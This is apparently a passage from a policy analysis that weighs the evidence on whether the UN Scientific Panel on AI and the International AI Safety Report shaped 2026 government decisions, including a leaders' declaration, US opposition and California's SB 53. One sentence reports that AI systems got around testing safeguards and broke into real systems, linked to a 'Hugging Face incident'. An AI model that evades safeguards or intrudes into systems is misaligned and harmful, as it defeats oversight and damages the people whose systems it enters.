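Their main conclusion about uptake is that governments are more likely to use an assessment they helped to make. Officials who comment on a draft have to read it, consult other ministries and work out their country's position, so they already know the findings when the report appears. Some participants thought it would be enough for governments to approve the outline and review the drafts, with the authors deciding the final text. If they are right, an expert body such as the UN Panel could use this approach to get much of the benefit of government involvement without the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

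Whether a government acts on a report also depends on which official receives it. Most countries' IPCC contact works in an environment or climate department or a weather service, and may have little authority over other ministries. The contact for an AI panel could easily have the same problem, for example if a junior digital ministry receives a report that the security services ought to act on.

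Poorer countries take part less in the IPCC, although Brazil, China and India are among the most active governments at its plenary meetings. Roughly 120 of the 195 member governments attend these meetings, and about 40 are active in them. A trust fund pays for delegates from developing countries to travel, but they may have to leave before the end if a meeting overruns. For the IPCC's fourth assessment, only half of the developing countries' contacts nominated authors, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. Some authors from poorer countries could not access the journals they were supposed to review, and others dropped out because of the time the work took.

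Some of these governments cannot afford their own scientific assessment, so they rely on the IPCC while having little influence over what it writes. Hughes and colleagues think governments are more likely to act on a report if people from their country worked on it, because those people can explain it at home. This is plausible, and it would apply to AI, where even fewer countries have their own specialists.

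### Geneva, July 2026

Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa asked whether UN member states would act, according to UN News. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended.

Speakers at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance cited the Panel. The EU's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), credits the Panel's preliminary findings with "an important contribution". The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, repeated a co-chair's remark that intelligence always comes with power, according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

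There is much less evidence that the Panel changed the discussion. It published its report on 1 July, five days before the meeting, and by then governments had been stating their views for months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

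The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, presents the Dialogue's four themes as a discussion of the Panel's findings. But at least three of them closely match subjects in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an account by the think tank CSIS of plans governments made before the Panel had any members.

At the launch of the Panel's report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, called the realities it described "impossible to set aside", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The meeting's co-chairs later saw agreement emerging in four areas, according to an abstract of their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise and its wide-ranging effects, the divides between countries, human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. But the abstract does not mention the Panel or its central warning that safeguards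 cannot keep pace with capabilities.

According to Tanner and colleagues, some participants at a policy forum later in July were more positive and thought the Panel's report had helped the UN go beyond capacity-building into safety and security. This would be influence of the second kind, but the forum's rules kept the speakers anonymous, and other participants found the Geneva discussion abstract.

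The Panel may have more influence on the vocabulary of later laws. In *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a research centre at Fudan University in China welcomed the report as a common starting point for all countries. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and warns that governments will carry this omission into their policies. Researchers could test this prediction by checking whether new laws copy the Panel's definition or the older ones from the OECD and the EU.

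### The September declaration

On 21 September, the day the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, a group of leaders called for tighter control of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. News reports, including one by dpa-AFX, gave the number of countries as 22.

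The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. According to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek report on the declaration, the leaders did not ask for a pause, and neither the United States nor China joined them.

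Guterres welcomed the declaration and the Panel's brief in a single statement, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The brief is unlikely to have led to the declaration, because twenty governments could hardly have read it and agreed on a text the same day. The leaders attribute the warnings to "leading scientists and executives" and do not mention the Panel. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to researchers, the heads of American AI companies and Guterres.

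The declaration refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, so the Hugging Face incident probably helped to prompt both documents. The Panel's July report may have made governments more receptive, and its members may have advised some of them privately, but neither the declaration nor the announcement contains evidence of this.

### The Secretary-General's September call

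In his 21 September statement welcoming the Panel's brief, Guterres also urged UN members to explore creating the kind of institution the leaders had proposed, WAM reported. His appeal could look like a response to the brief.

But he had held much the same position before the brief appeared. At a press conference on 16 September he asked for guardrails and a coordinated global effort, and said the world could not ignore the concerns of people who develop AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In July he had called for a global system of governance. The Panel seems to have given him more support for something he already wanted. He also cannot create a new institution himself, since that depends on the member states.

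### The American government

The United States opposed UN work on AI before the Panel had written anything. In September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, the United States said at the Security Council that it rejected all multilateral governance of AI, CSIS reports. When the General Assembly voted on the Panel's members in February 2026, the American representative said her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, AP (2026) reported. Eight days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP (2026).

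The Panel's two publications have not visibly changed this. The United States sent a senior adviser to Geneva, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that two days after the September brief, Kratsios told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", but also said that the United States supports international dialogue.

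The American government has also taken some precautions. In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order came a month before the Panel's first report, so the Panel cannot have caused it. The government seems willing to have American agencies, but not outside bodies, examine some of the same risks.

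### Influence with a paper trail

The clearest case of influence so far is California's SB 53. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July forum said that the law's incident-reporting rules draw on the International AI Safety Report and on the state's own report on frontier AI.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill and asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their report, which cites the Safety Report, came out in June 2025 and recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. The next month State Senator Scott Wiener expanded another AI bill, SB 53, and said he was following the group's recommendations. Wiener had also sponsored the vetoed bill, which was stricter than SB 53, so he wanted a law before he had read either report. The experts seem to have changed what was in the law, and perhaps made it easier for Newsom to sign.

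Forum participants also said that the Safety Report's categories of risk, such as misuse and malfunctions, appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks. That would be remarkable influence for a report that Britain commissioned. But Tanner and colleagues do not name the speakers or the legal provisions, so readers cannot easily check the claim.

The comparison with the UN Panel is a little unfair because the first full Safety Report came out in January 2025, 18 months before the Panel published anything.

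| Event | Link to an expert body | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | EU and UN speakers cited the UN Panel. | Documented citation. Only anonymous participants report a wider effect. |
| Leaders' declaration, September 2026 | It came out on the same day as the Panel's brief and does not name the Panel. | Probably a shared cause, the Hugging Face incident. |
| Guterres's call, September 2026 | It came in the statement that welcomed the Panel's brief. | Only the timing fits, and he had made similar calls earlier. |
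| US position | Officials rejected global governance before and after the Panel's reports. | No visible influence. |
| California's SB 53 | The state's experts cited the Safety Report, and the bill's sponsor followed the state's experts. | Documented but indirect influence on a decision. |
| Chinese AI law | Forum participants said that it uses the Safety Report's categories. | Reported influence that outsiders cannot easily check. |

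### Could an international panel polarise the issue?

Some people who worry about AI risk would rather not have a body that looks like the IPCC. They fear it would lead voters to treat AI the way they treat climate change. People who resent international institutions may reject a warning because it came from one, and opponents of regulation would have an obvious target. On this view, national experts would be more persuasive, at least in the United States.

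In September Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", likened them to the alarm about climate change and blamed radical left Democrats, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". These attacks were on AI safety warnings and global regulation in general, so they are not evidence that the Panel made the argument more partisan.

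The history of climate politics does not show that the IPCC caused the division between Republicans and Democrats over global warming. In 1997, when the IPCC was nine years old and had published two full assessments, Gallup found that just under half of Republicans and of Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did. The gap opened after governments had negotiated a treaty with costly targets.

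IPBES has caused little partisan conflict, but few American voters follow biodiversity. Ozone is a better test because ozone policy affected large companies and household products. The US Senate still approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. In 2022, when climate policy was deeply partisan, 21 Republicans helped approve an amendment to the protocol on refrigerants that warm the climate. American manufacturers, which had substitutes to sell, supported the amendment.

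Limiting an expert body to one country's experts does not protect it from political attack. The vaccine committee that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed in 2025 was entirely American, and he targeted it because he opposed the consequences of its advice. Any AI panel could expect similar treatment once its findings began to lose someone money or votes.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can still avoid making this worse. In July its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. The panel was less cautious in its September brief, where it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a phrase that at the UN usually refers to joint action by states against threats to peace. Guterres then praised the brief in the same statement as the proposal for a new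 international institution. An American official who opposes the institution now has a reason to distrust the science as well.
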